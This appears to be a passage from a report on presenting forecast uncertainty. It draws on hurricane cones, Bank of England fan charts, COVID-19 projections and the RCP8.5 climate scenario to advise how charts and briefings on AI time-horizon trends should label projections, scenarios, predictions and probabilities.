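The best-known band of this kind is the US National Hurricane Center's "cone of uncertainty". According to PreventionWeb, it first appeared in 2002, and earlier maps showed only a line for the storm's forecast track. The cone starts at the storm and widens as the forecast extends further. It shows where the centre of the storm will probably go, but not how big the storm is or where it will do damage.

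*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes how residents misread the hurricane forecast cone. The central line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore well to the south, still inside the cone. Some residents watched only the line and were taken by surprise. Others thought the cone showed the area in danger and assumed that places outside it were safe.

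Experiments found that people also mistake the cone for the storm's size. *Non-expert Interpretations of Hurricane Forecast Uncertainty Visualizations* (Ruginski, Boone and colleagues, 2016) showed each participant one of five displays and asked how much damage the storm would do to an offshore oil rig. Three displays were versions of the cone, one was a single track, and one was a set of possible tracks. Damage estimates depended on the display, and people who saw the cone tended to answer as if the storm grew over time. A follow-up, *Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017), confirmed that people can mistake the widening cone for a growing storm.

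The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* describes the current method for making the cone. For each forecast time, forecasters draw a circle large enough to have contained 67% of their errors over the previous five years, and the cone encloses all the circles. So the storm's centre will be outside the circle for a given forecast time about a third of the time. Dangerous wind and rain can also extend far from the centre.

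The National Weather Service's *Operational Implementation of the National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Track and Error* (2026) describes how forecasters changed the cone's appearance that year. Since about 15 May, the standard map has shown wind warnings for inland areas as well as the coast, which gives people outside the cone a direct sign that they may be in danger. The cone is now solid white for all five days. Days four and five used to be dotted, so readers have lost a cue that the later part of the forecast is less certain.

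During the 2026 season, the National Hurricane Center also issued an experimental cone that uses ellipses instead of circles. An ellipse can show different amounts of error along the storm's forecast track and to either side of it. The experimental cone aims to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time, up from 67%. This should reduce the number of surprises, but it doesn't address people's confusion of the cone's size with the storm's.

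Readers may misread a widening band on an AI chart much as they misread a hurricane forecast cone, although nobody seems to have tested this. They might think that the band shows the range of models on the market, or that an outcome outside it can't happen. Hurricane forecasters can base the cone's width on five years of their own errors. AI forecasters have made few comparable forecasts, so a band on their charts mostly reflects assumptions.

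### Several lines instead of a band

A designer can draw several possible futures as separate lines instead of a band. In experiments by Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, people who saw a set of hurricane tracks understood the spread of possible outcomes better than those who saw a forecast cone. But they gave a track too much weight when it ran through the place they were asked about. An official preparing a plan for 2028 could likewise give too much weight to a line that reaches an alarming threshold that year.

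*Multiple Forecast Visualizations* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) tested charts that show forecasts as separate lines, using real COVID-19 forecasts and 1,299 participants across three studies. Each participant saw recent US deaths followed by one or more forecasts and predicted how the trend would continue. The charts varied in the number and colours of the forecasts, and some showed a 95% confidence interval instead of separate lines.

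Participants who saw the 95% interval were the most likely to mispredict how deaths would change, even though it was among the displays they trusted most. They trusted intervals labelled 50% or 25% almost as much, so they can't have paid much attention to the percentage. Trust in charts with several forecasts rose with the number of lines and levelled off at six to nine.

These were forecasts from different research teams, each with its own model of the epidemic. Nine lines drawn by slightly varying one doubling time would look similar but contain much less information. For an AI trend, it makes more sense to draw a few lines that differ for a reason the reader can understand, such as one that follows the pace since 2023 and one that follows the slower pace since 2019. Starting from a time horizon of 4.8 hours, those lines would reach a working month after about 20 and 36 months. Each line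 can have its doubling time written at the end.

### Animated outcomes

A chart can also show a set of possible lines one at a time. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) tested short animations in which each frame shows one possible outcome, drawn at random according to its probability. The viewer can count how often something happens instead of interpreting an error bar. If model B is above model A in eight frames out of ten, there is about an 80% chance that B is better.

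The participants judged comparisons between two or three quantities much more accurately with the animation than with error bars or violin plots, which are shapes that are wider where values are more likely. For questions about a single quantity, accuracy was mostly similar with all three. An animation would therefore not help much with the question "How long is this model's time horizon?" but might help with "Is the new model really better than the last one?"

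*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) tested a task closer to trend forecasting. Participants saw a noisy series and decided which of two underlying trends had produced it. For reference, they were shown how each trend could look with random noise, as an animation, a set of lines or error bars. With the animation, they could tell the trends apart on weaker evidence than with the lines or error bars. The task resembles judging whether a new model's result means that AI progress has sped up.

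Animation is impractical for most briefings, which officials read on paper or as PDF files. A screenshot of an animation captures only a single frame, which shows one random outcome and no sign of uncertainty. An animation can work in a live presentation, or on a web page that also has a static version for people to copy.

### What happened to the Bank of England's fan charts

For decades, the Bank of England drew its inflation and growth forecasts as fan charts, with shaded bands that spread out from the most likely path and were darkest in the middle. In 2024, it published a review of its forecasting by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Bernanke wrote that focusing on one central forecast could lead the public to underestimate the enormous uncertainty, which the fan charts were meant to prevent. But he found that the charts had "significant conceptual problems" and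 conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and he recommended dropping them.

An uncertainty band has no clear meaning if the line in the middle isn't what the forecasters expect. The Bank of England's central forecast sometimes differed from what its rate-setters expected, because by convention it assumed that interest rates would follow market prices and that the government would do only what it had announced. In February 2021, the Bank had to leave out an extension of the UK's furlough scheme (which paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic), although most people expected one. The government announced the extension shortly afterwards, and unemployment turned out lower than the forecast.

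Another problem is that bands based on past errors are too narrow when the world changes. The Bank's typical error when forecasting inflation a year ahead was 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 but 4.6 points from the spring of 2021 to the autumn of 2023. If the earlier errors had followed a bell curve, a 90% band based on them would have reached only about one point either side of the forecast. Outside forecasters had similar errors of 0.62 and 4.67 points.

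*Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) defends the fan chart. Alan Taylor, one of the Bank's rate-setters, blames the chart's poor reputation on a sometimes faulty central forecast and on the way the Bank mixed statistics from past errors with its own judgment. He thinks the idea was sound because the chart reminded people that single forecasts are fragile, and he points out that removing it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

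In April 2026, during an energy shock, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Scenario A used the energy prices that markets expected, B assumed a longer-lasting shock, and C used prices so high that markets implied only about a 5% chance of exceeding them. The assumed effect on wages and other prices also grew stronger from A to C. The scenarios showed readers what might cause a bad outcome, which a fan chart can't do, but the Bank didn't assign them probabilities.

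The scenarios soon had critics inside the Bank as well. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, said they encouraged each rate-setter to look for a scenario of their own and made it harder to reach a collective view. Taylor cites a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former rate-setter, that people tend to assume the middle scenario is the forecast when there is an odd number of them.

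Goodhart's point is a good reason to draw two or four lines on an AI chart instead of three. If one line shows the recent pace and the other shows the long-run pace, readers have no middle line to mistake for the forecast. If the forecaster thinks one is more likely, they should say so in the label.

### When the test is too easy

All these displays depend on a test that can still measure the newest model. In spring 2026, METR's suite was losing that ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings. None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval, at more than twice that length, came entirely from the shape of the fitted curve.

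When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was using. Claude Mythos was the last model on that version of the chart, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

A chart can mislead readers when a model's time horizon exceeds the 16 hours that the test can reliably measure. Plotting an estimate of 20 hours as an ordinary point makes it look as reliable as the older points below it. Leaving the model out makes progress seem to stop. Plotting every such model at 16 hours is worse, because models with true time horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours would form a flat line that looks like a slowdown in AI progress rather than a limit of the test.

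Writing "more than 16 hours" would also be wrong, because METR's notice means that an estimate above 16 hours can't be trusted, and the true value could be below 16 hours. If a new model gets an estimate of 20 hours with an interval of 7 to 90 hours, the designer can shade the part of the chart above 16 hours and label it "Beyond what this test can measure". The model appears as a vertical bar that starts at 7 hours, enters the shaded area and ends in an arrow, with no point for a best estimate. The trend line should use only the models below the limit and become dashed where it enters the shaded area.

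A chart that adds results from a harder test should give them a different symbol and show some models' results on both tests, so that readers can see whether the two agree. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger suite, and it reports that the new values were mostly within the old intervals. Even with a longer suite, it remains uncertain how long the tasks take people. Newsroom America describes the human times for the much longer tasks in the November 2026 update as "estimated", and expert estimates have been less accurate than timings.

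For the invented model, the caption could read:

> The bar for the newest model has no upper end because this test has too few long tasks to measure one. The model's time horizon is probably at least 7 hours, if METR's figures for how long the tasks take people are right. The test cannot show how much longer the time horizon is, or whether progress has sped up or slowed since the previous model.

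## Saying whether a line is a projection, a scenario or a prediction

A forecaster can use the same dotted line on a chart to make three different claims. Suppose the leading model has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours in January 2027, and the line rises from there to 160 hours, about a working month, in May 2028.

If the line is a projection, the forecaster means only that doubling every four months leads to 160 hours. If it is a scenario, it is part of a story about one possible future, perhaps one in which companies keep building data centres at today's rate and no government intervenes. If it is a prediction, the forecaster expects models to reach about 160 hours around May 2028.

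If the real figure in May 2028 turns out to be 60 hours, the prediction was wrong. The projection was wrong only if the doubling time was already something other than four months when the forecaster drew the line. Most scenarios don't happen, so a critic of the scenario would have to show that it was never plausible. "It was only a projection" is therefore a convenient excuse, and readers will believe it only if the forecaster called the line a projection at the start.

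Labeling a line as a projection or a scenario is often not enough. In two cases from the pandemic and one from climate science, experts attached conditions to a number, and many readers still took it for a prediction.

### Fifty thousand cases a day

On 21 September 2020, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, gave a public briefing on COVID-19. Vallance showed a chart of daily reported cases, which had reached about 3,000 in mid-September. From there, the chart showed cases doubling every week, to about 50,000 a day in mid-October. Vallance said this would be expected to lead to 200 or more deaths a day by mid-November (Vallance and Whitty, 2020, *Chief Scientific Advisor and Chief Medical Officer briefing on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, official transcript).

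He said twice that the chart was not a prediction. He called continued doubling "quite a big if" and said measures already in place should slow the spread. He said the challenge was to make sure the doubling time did not stay at seven days.

The BBC's headline was "UK faces 50,000 cases a day by October without action", according to News Sniffer's *Covid-19*, which records changes to news stories. Michigan Public (2020) reported that cases "could reach" that level and called the figure a warning based on current trends. The Canary's *If we don't take action, the UK could see '500,000 coronavirus cases'* (2020) overstated the number tenfold.

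The BBC headline replaced Vallance's condition, that the doubling continued, with a different one, that nobody acted. The two are equivalent only if nothing except new action could slow the doubling, and Vallance had just said that existing measures should slow it. The headline therefore turned arithmetic into a prediction of what would happen if the government did nothing more.

Many critics also treated the chart as a prediction. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, quotes the Conservative MP Lucy Allan, who called it a "sensationalist worst case scenario graph". Others compared it with France and Spain, where reported cases had grown more slowly.

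Full Fact's own criticism is more useful. The words "not a prediction" applied to the future, but Vallance also said the epidemic was doubling roughly every seven days, which was a claim about the present. Seven days was at the fast end of the published estimates. SAGE, the scientific advisory group that Vallance and Whitty chaired, had just estimated growth at 2–7% a day, although its estimate covered the previous several weeks and may have missed a recent acceleration. The table applies each rate to the same number of cases in mid-September.

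| Growth per day | Doubling time | Cases a day on 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (bottom of SAGE's range) | 35 days | about 5,300 |
| 7% (top of SAGE's range) | 10 days | about 21,600 |
| 10% (Vallance's chart) | 7 days | 49,000 |

The next day, the prime minister told Parliament that the advisers had warned of a doubling time "between seven and 20 days". Vallance had mentioned only seven days in public. A chart showing both ends of that range would have run from about 8,000 to 49,000 cases a day, which nobody could have reduced to a single headline number.

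The briefing would seem alarmist to someone who checked it against reported cases, but too mild to someone who checked it against deaths. On 13 October the UK reported about 17,000 new cases. Oke, Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *Tracking UK Covid-19 cases*, had followed the projection day by day and concluded that it "was not realised". But reported cases include only the infections that tests find, and Full Fact had warned that the UK was unlikely to report 49,000 cases in a day because confirming them would take so many tests. By mid-November the UK was reporting about 400 deaths a day, twice the figure in the briefing.

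### Half a million deaths or twenty thousand

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which estimated that COVID-19 could kill up to 510,000 people in the UK and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no controls and people didn't change their behaviour. AIER, an American economic research institute, points out that the report described this outcome as unlikely, but that media outlets widely reported it as the team's prediction.

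On 25 March, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower. Truth or Fiction (2020) quotes the first report of his testimony, from New Scientist, which mentioned the restrictions on people's movements and the planned increase in hospital capacity.

The Washington Examiner then reported in a headline that the scientist who "predicted 500K coronavirus deaths" had revised the figure "to 20K or fewer". The Daily Wire called it a "change of tune". TheBlaze wrote that Ferguson had "drastically revised his estimates", and that 20,000 was "a far cry" from the 510,000 who could die "if shutdown measures weren't taken". TheBlaze compared the two figures even though the same sentence included the condition that made the comparison invalid.

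To show that Ferguson had retracted anything, a reporter would have needed to compare two figures for the same condition. The next day, Ferguson said that the estimate without controls was still about 500,000 deaths, as Washington Examiner's *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged* reports. National Review found that the original report already contained death tolls below 20,000 in its runs with lockdowns that switched on and off. The team had raised its estimate of how easily the virus spread. The Ferret, a Scottish fact-checker, later rated a widely shared claim about Ferguson's record false and called it misleading to say that he had predicted 500,000 deaths.

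The UK's official death toll passed 20,000 in late April 2020, so the low figure proved wrong. It was also the figure closest to a prediction, because its condition (the restrictions then in force) held and Ferguson had said what he expected.

Nobody could test the 510,000 figure in the same way because its condition never came about, but researchers can still check whether such a figure follows from its assumptions. According to Imperial College London, a team in Edinburgh re-ran the model and found that, without an effective vaccine, none of the proposed mitigation strategies would have brought the predicted deaths below 200,000. That supports the calculation, but it can't show whether people would have carried on as normal while hundreds of thousands died, which seems doubtful.

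### How a worst case became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is a climate scenario published in 2011, one of four "representative concentration pathways" that researchers fed into climate models. In this scenario, global carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple over the century, coal use grows about fivefold, and by 2100 greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface.

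Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, describes how RCP8.5 came to be called "business as usual". Its developers chose it from the high end, around the 90th percentile, of published scenarios without climate policy, and wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the four RCPs. But the paper describing it, by Keywan Riahi and colleagues, called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning that its emissions were high even among business-as-usual scenarios. Other researchers shortened this to "business as usual", and Riahi has since said he regrets not being clearer.

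Another, practical reason was that RCP8.5 was the only one of the four without climate policy, so anyone comparing a world with policy to a world without it had to use it. The more detailed scenarios that would have offered alternatives arrived about five years late, after hundreds of papers had used the label. One South Korean study, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, describes RCP8.5 as what happens "if the current carbon dioxide emissions continue", though emissions in the scenario triple.

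*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that the 90th percentile doesn't imply a 10% chance of a higher outcome, because nobody designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely. Similarly, if one of ten lines on a chart of AI scenarios reaches a threshold by 2028, that doesn't mean the chance of reaching it by then is 10%.

In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that the "business as usual" story was misleading. They argued that current policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, not 5°C, and that presenting the worst case as likely could make people defeatist and make climate action look more expensive than it is. They added that if scientists publish scenarios without saying how likely they are, users will assign likelihoods themselves. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021)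 summarises their case and the replies.

The climate scientist Michael Mann was unhappy with how people were using the argument. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) noted that a Wall Street Journal op-ed dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather. His worry is fair, but it has no bearing on whether RCP8.5 was likely.

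That August, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied that scenarios are planning tools, not forecasts, so RCP8.5 couldn't be misleading. But they also defended its accuracy. According to their institute's press release, *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020), RCP8.5's total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real total, and it was the best match for current and stated policies up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that this match depended on very uncertain figures for emissions from land use, such as deforestation, and that current policies were closer to the two middle scenarios.

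A running total is a poor test because it is slow to show a change of direction. Suppose a scenario has emissions growing by 3% a year for 15 years, while real emissions grow at that rate for ten years and then stay flat. After 15 years the real total is only 3% below the scenario's, but yearly emissions are 14% below and the gap is widening. Something similar happened with RCP8.5. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, report that emissions roughly followed it until the early 2010s, then flattened, and over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the middle scenarios.

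The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium saw the dispute as between people who want scenarios to be realistic and people who want them to be useful. An emergency planner needs to know about a bad case even if it is unlikely, while an official setting an ordinary budget needs the likely case. RCP8.5 could serve the planner well, as long as nobody presented it to the budget official as business as usual.

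### The new climate scenarios and the politics of 2026

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the design of seven replacement scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judge emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "implausible" because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. Final versions followed on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) calculates that the highest new scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for the old one. The medium scenario, which assumes current policies stay unchanged, leads to 2.9°C.

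Van Vuuren and colleagues have fixed some of the communication problems. They no longer include a scenario with no climate policy, so none can be labelled "business as usual", and they name each scenario for its emissions. But they give no probabilities, because estimating them requires subjective choices that researchers in the field don't agree on. They also had to warn readers that the medium scenario is not the "most likely" one. Many people will assume it is when the scenarios have names like High, Medium and Low.

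On 16 May 2026, US President Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had "just admitted" that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues explain that the committee, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), doesn't produce or own the scenarios and had published nothing calling any of them wrong. Even Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, wrote of "the IPCC's likely elimination of RCP8.5". An executive order from May 2025 was more accurate than Trump's post. It correctly stated that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome.

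Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, calls the retirement of the old scenarios "huge news". The NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, calls it routine, since researchers write new scenarios for every round of modelling. He also defends high-end scenarios as a research tool, because researchers studying a world 4°C warmer, for example, need enough model runs that get that hot. But he concedes that banks and consultants have used the projections "as if they were real predictions", and that people planning for climate change have often assumed that a particular scenario was the most likely. Retiring the scenarios can therefore be a major change for a bank that built its risk estimates on RCP8.5, even if modellers consider it routine.

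### Several curves through the same AI results

Climate researchers could not have picked the right scenario in 2015 from past emissions, and AI forecasters have the same difficulty with time horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four trajectories that fit METR's results up to GPT-5.2 equally well, and extended them far into the future. The table gives the average forecast dates at which each trajectory reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years.

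| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Doubling that speeds up (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Free to speed up or slow down (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off at a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The post seems to use a calendar month of about 720 hours rather than a working month of 167, which would explain why its dates are later than most. METR's November 2026 figure of about a working week makes a very low ceiling less likely, but is still well short of either month.

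A METR researcher replied that the steady and slightly accelerating curves would probably fit best if the post included results back to 2019. When the post's author added those results, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, though a single smooth curve fitted poorly around the change of pace in about 2024. The author also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date, but the data gave no indication of what that date should be.

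A simple calculation shows why the past helps so little. Suppose the time horizon is 10 hours and the next doubling takes four months. After that, each doubling may take 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Doublings | Time horizon | 10% less time each | Same time each | 10% more time each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 hours | 7.6 months | 8 months | 8.4 months |
| 5 | 320 hours | 16 months | 20 months | 24 months |
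| 10 | 10,240 hours | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| 20 | 10.5 million hours | 35 months | 80 months | 229 months |

If the first doubling takes d months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before it, n doublings take d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months. When d is 4 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/0.1 = 40 months if r = 0.9, but only ten fit into 64 months if r = 1.1.

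After two doublings, the three curves are less than a month apart, well within the usual error in a single model's time horizon. An official would already have made the decisions that depended on the curves by the time measurements could separate them.

The AI Futures model, from the group behind the scenario AI 2027, estimates when AI will first be able to do all of an AI company's coding (an "automated coder"). One of its inputs, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa reports that changing this input alone can move the date from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on what it should be. Anyone who puts a single year from such a model into a briefing is relying on one value for that input, perhaps without knowing it.

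### Extending the line anyway

One argument for extending the trend in a straight line is that the time horizon has doubled roughly 16 times since GPT-2, and people have expected the trend to break before. Kwa considers the long-run slope and its extension to a working month the most important results of the original paper, and he stands by both. The measurements cover such a wide range that it would hardly change the slope if GPT-2's true figure were half a second or three seconds.

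A straight line also needs the fewest assumptions. Anyone who bends it has to decide when and how sharply, and the data aren't enough to determine either. The reanalysis found no support for growth slower than steady doubling, at least with the curve that allowed for it.

One argument for expecting the line to bend upwards is that an AI able to do any intellectual work a person can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up at some point. Kwa calls this a good argument, but it doesn't establish when that would happen. The trend could stay straight for another ten doublings, or automating AI research could bend it sooner.

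The trend could bend downward because companies can't multiply their spending on chips and electricity forever. RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, also shows the risk of assuming that rapid growth will continue. When researchers published it, global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and McSweeney and colleagues write that further rapid growth "seemed realistic". That growth stopped within a few years, partly because of cheaper clean energy and climate policy.

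The tasks may also change. Kwa expects that different reasonable choices of very long tasks could give quite different trends, so a future model may not have a single time horizon.

For the next two doublings or so, these arguments hardly affect the forecast, and extending the line is the sensible default. Over five doublings or more, the assumed shape of the curve starts to matter more than the measurements, so a single line is hard to defend, whether it is labelled a projection, a scenario or a prediction.

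### Forecasts that prompt action

Vallance hoped the line he showed would prove wrong. A forecast is self-defeating if people respond to it in ways that stop it coming true, and this makes it very hard to judge afterwards. When such a forecast turns out wrong, supporters credit the warning and critics call it a false alarm, and the outcome is consistent with both explanations.

RCP8.5 is an example of the disagreement. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute only part of the change to policy and technology. The provisional version of the new medium scenario was about 1.7°C cooler in 2100 than RCP8.5. They estimate that policy and technology account for about 0.7°C of that difference,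 because the scenarios without climate policy already averaged about 3.5°C, only 0.7°C above the new medium scenario. By their estimate, the other 1°C of warming was never likely to happen.

They stress that nobody can know this precisely, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. It also doesn't show that the scenario prompted the progress. Solar power, for instance, got cheaper partly because of research and subsidies that began decades before RCP8.5.

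An AI forecast could easily lead to the same argument. Suppose an agency publishes the projection of 160 hours by May 2028, the government then limits the computing power that companies may use, and the time horizon in May 2028 turns out to be 60 hours. The agency can prepare for this by listing in advance what the line depends on, such as computing power continuing to grow at its current rate. If computing power grew that fast and the time horizon still fell short, the limits can't be the reason, and the line was too steep. If the growth slowed, the condition wasn't met, and the shortfall isn't evidence for or against the projection.

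A second line showing the policy's expected effect would also help, because people could check it against what happened. Vallance said existing measures should slow the spread but not by how much, so the public had no number for what he expected. A forecaster who publishes only conditional lines can never be shown to be wrong, and after a few years officials will reasonably stop listening.

A forecast can also help itself come true. Investors who read that AI will soon do month-long tasks might put more money into data centres, which could speed up progress. Readers could detect this by checking the same list of conditions, since computing power would have grown faster than the forecaster assumed.

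### Wording and line styles

The solid line on a chart should end at the last measurement. After that, each kind of claim needs its own style.

| Claim | On the chart | Label | What would show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Dashed line with the condition written along it | "If task length keeps doubling every four months" | The pace was already different when the forecaster drew the line |
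| Scenario | Thin coloured lines, each named after its main assumption | "Computing power levels off in 2027" | The story contradicts itself or was never plausible |
| Prediction | A bar across the expected dates, with no line leading to it | "We expect 160 hours between these dates" | It doesn't happen |

Nobody seems to have tested these styles on readers. The bar for a prediction is mainly meant to stop people from treating every line on the chart as a prediction. Naming scenarios after their assumptions avoids the problem with the label "Medium" and gives journalists something to quote besides the number.

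The verb matters too, since "will" suits a prediction and "would" suits a projection. "Could" is best avoided because it is true of almost anything, so readers can't tell whether the writer thinks the outcome is likely. Michigan Public's "could reach" was accurate but didn't show that Vallance expected the spread to slow.

For the invented example, a briefing could use this wording:

> If the length of software tasks that leading AI models complete in about half of attempts kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 10 hours in January 2027 to about 160 hours, a working month, by May 2028. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach 160 hours in May 2029. We expect the actual date to fall between these two.

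Only the last sentence is a prediction, and forecasters should leave it out or change it if they don't believe it. The other two begin with their conditions, because people who shorten a text tend to cut from the end. An office that expects press coverage can write its own headline: "If pace holds, AI will pass half of month-long software tests by May 2028".

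## Putting probabilities into words and numbers

A prediction needs a probability, because "we expect" can mean anything from slightly more likely than not to nearly certain. Politicians mostly express probabilities in words, and listeners can come away with a different probability than the speaker meant without noticing.

On 3 February 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Berger asked the UK government when it thought AI superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong answered for the government that there was considerable debate, and that "some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030". Berger then thanked him for saying that superintelligence "is expected to emerge" within a couple of years, and Leong did not correct her. The quotations are from Parallel Parliament's (2026) copy of Hansard, Parliament's official record.

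Berger's version left out the debate. It replaced "some experts", which could mean any number of people, with "is expected", which leaves out who expects it. It also changed "could", which fits almost any chance, to "expected", which most people would take to mean more likely than not. And it shortened "by 2030", which was four or five years away depending on whether 2030 itself counts, to a couple of years.

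Suppose 30 out of 100 experts put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 40%, and the other 70 put it at 5%. The average is 15.5%, and none of the experts thinks it more likely than not, yet Leong's sentence would still fairly describe their views.

Later in the exchange, the Conservative peer Lord Ranger said of artificial general intelligence that "most experts predict this to happen between 2040 and 2045, if at all". The three speakers had therefore each named a different event. Even if Leong and Ranger had meant the same event, both could have been right, because an expert whose middle estimate is 2042 might well see a 10% chance by 2030. Nobody gave a probability, so the House heard dates more than a decade apart and had no way to reconcile them.

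People also disagree widely about what words like "could" mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports from earlier research that "possible" has the widest spread of interpretations of any common probability term, with some people taking it to mean almost zero and others almost 50%. According to studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people also think the same word means a higher probability when the event it describes is more severe or more common. Superintelligence would be very consequential but has never happened, so the first effect would raise a listener's estimate and the second would lower it, and a speaker can't know which will be larger.

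### Two official scales

Two groups that regularly advise governments have defined their probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a scale from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). British intelligence analysts use the Probability Yardstick, published in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

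| IPCC term | Probability | UK intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | over 99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Very likely | over 90% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | over 66% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
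| Exceptionally unlikely | under 1% | Remote chance | up to 5% |

The IPCC's terms overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British terms have small gaps between them. The same word can also mean different things on the two scales. A 60% chance is "likely" to a British intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. An AI forecaster who uses either scale therefore has to say which one.

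The UK guidance would have ruled out Leong's sentence because it warns analysts against phrases such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without making clear what it is. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also says analysts should explain any probability wording that isn't on the yardstick.

A forecast that uses a term from the yardstick is still unclear if the event it describes is vague. In January, according to Parallel Parliament, a minister called continued growth in AI capabilities "almost certain", which on the yardstick means a chance of at least 95%. That probability is easy to defend if "growth" means any improvement, but much harder if it means that the pace of the previous 18 months will continue. Professionals also don't always stick to their own scales. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide variety of phrases,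 leave out some of the standard ones and may use others in non-standard ways.

### Probability and confidence in the analysis

Both systems have a second scale for the strength of the evidence. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high. Its *Technical Summary* explains that the rating depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how much the evidence agrees. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

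An ordinary coin and a badly bent one, whose bias nobody knows, illustrate the difference between probability and confidence. Before any tosses, the chance of heads is 50% for both, but confidence in that figure is high for the ordinary coin and low for the bent one. If each then lands heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the ordinary coin should barely move. For the bent coin, the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 11/12, or about 92%, if every degree of bias seemed equally plausible at the start. Confidence therefore indicates how far new evidence could move the probability, and the UK guidance describes it in much the same way.

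AI forecasts need both a probability and a statement of confidence in the evidence behind it, because some rest on far better evidence than others. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the leading time horizon will double in the next five months, and also a 60% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by 2035. Years of measurements support the first figure, and one new model is unlikely to change it much. The second depends on assumptions about jobs that no test covers, so a single surprising result could move it to 30% or 80%. An official can make ordinary plans around the first forecast, but should keep any decision based on the second easy to reverse.

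On the British criteria, a forecast based on METR's trend gets a mixed rating because the test has few long tasks and many different curves fit the results. "Moderate" seems fair for a forecast a few months ahead, and "low" for one several years ahead.

"Our confidence in this estimate is low" is clearer than "we have low confidence that AI will reach this level by 2030," which sounds like a low probability.

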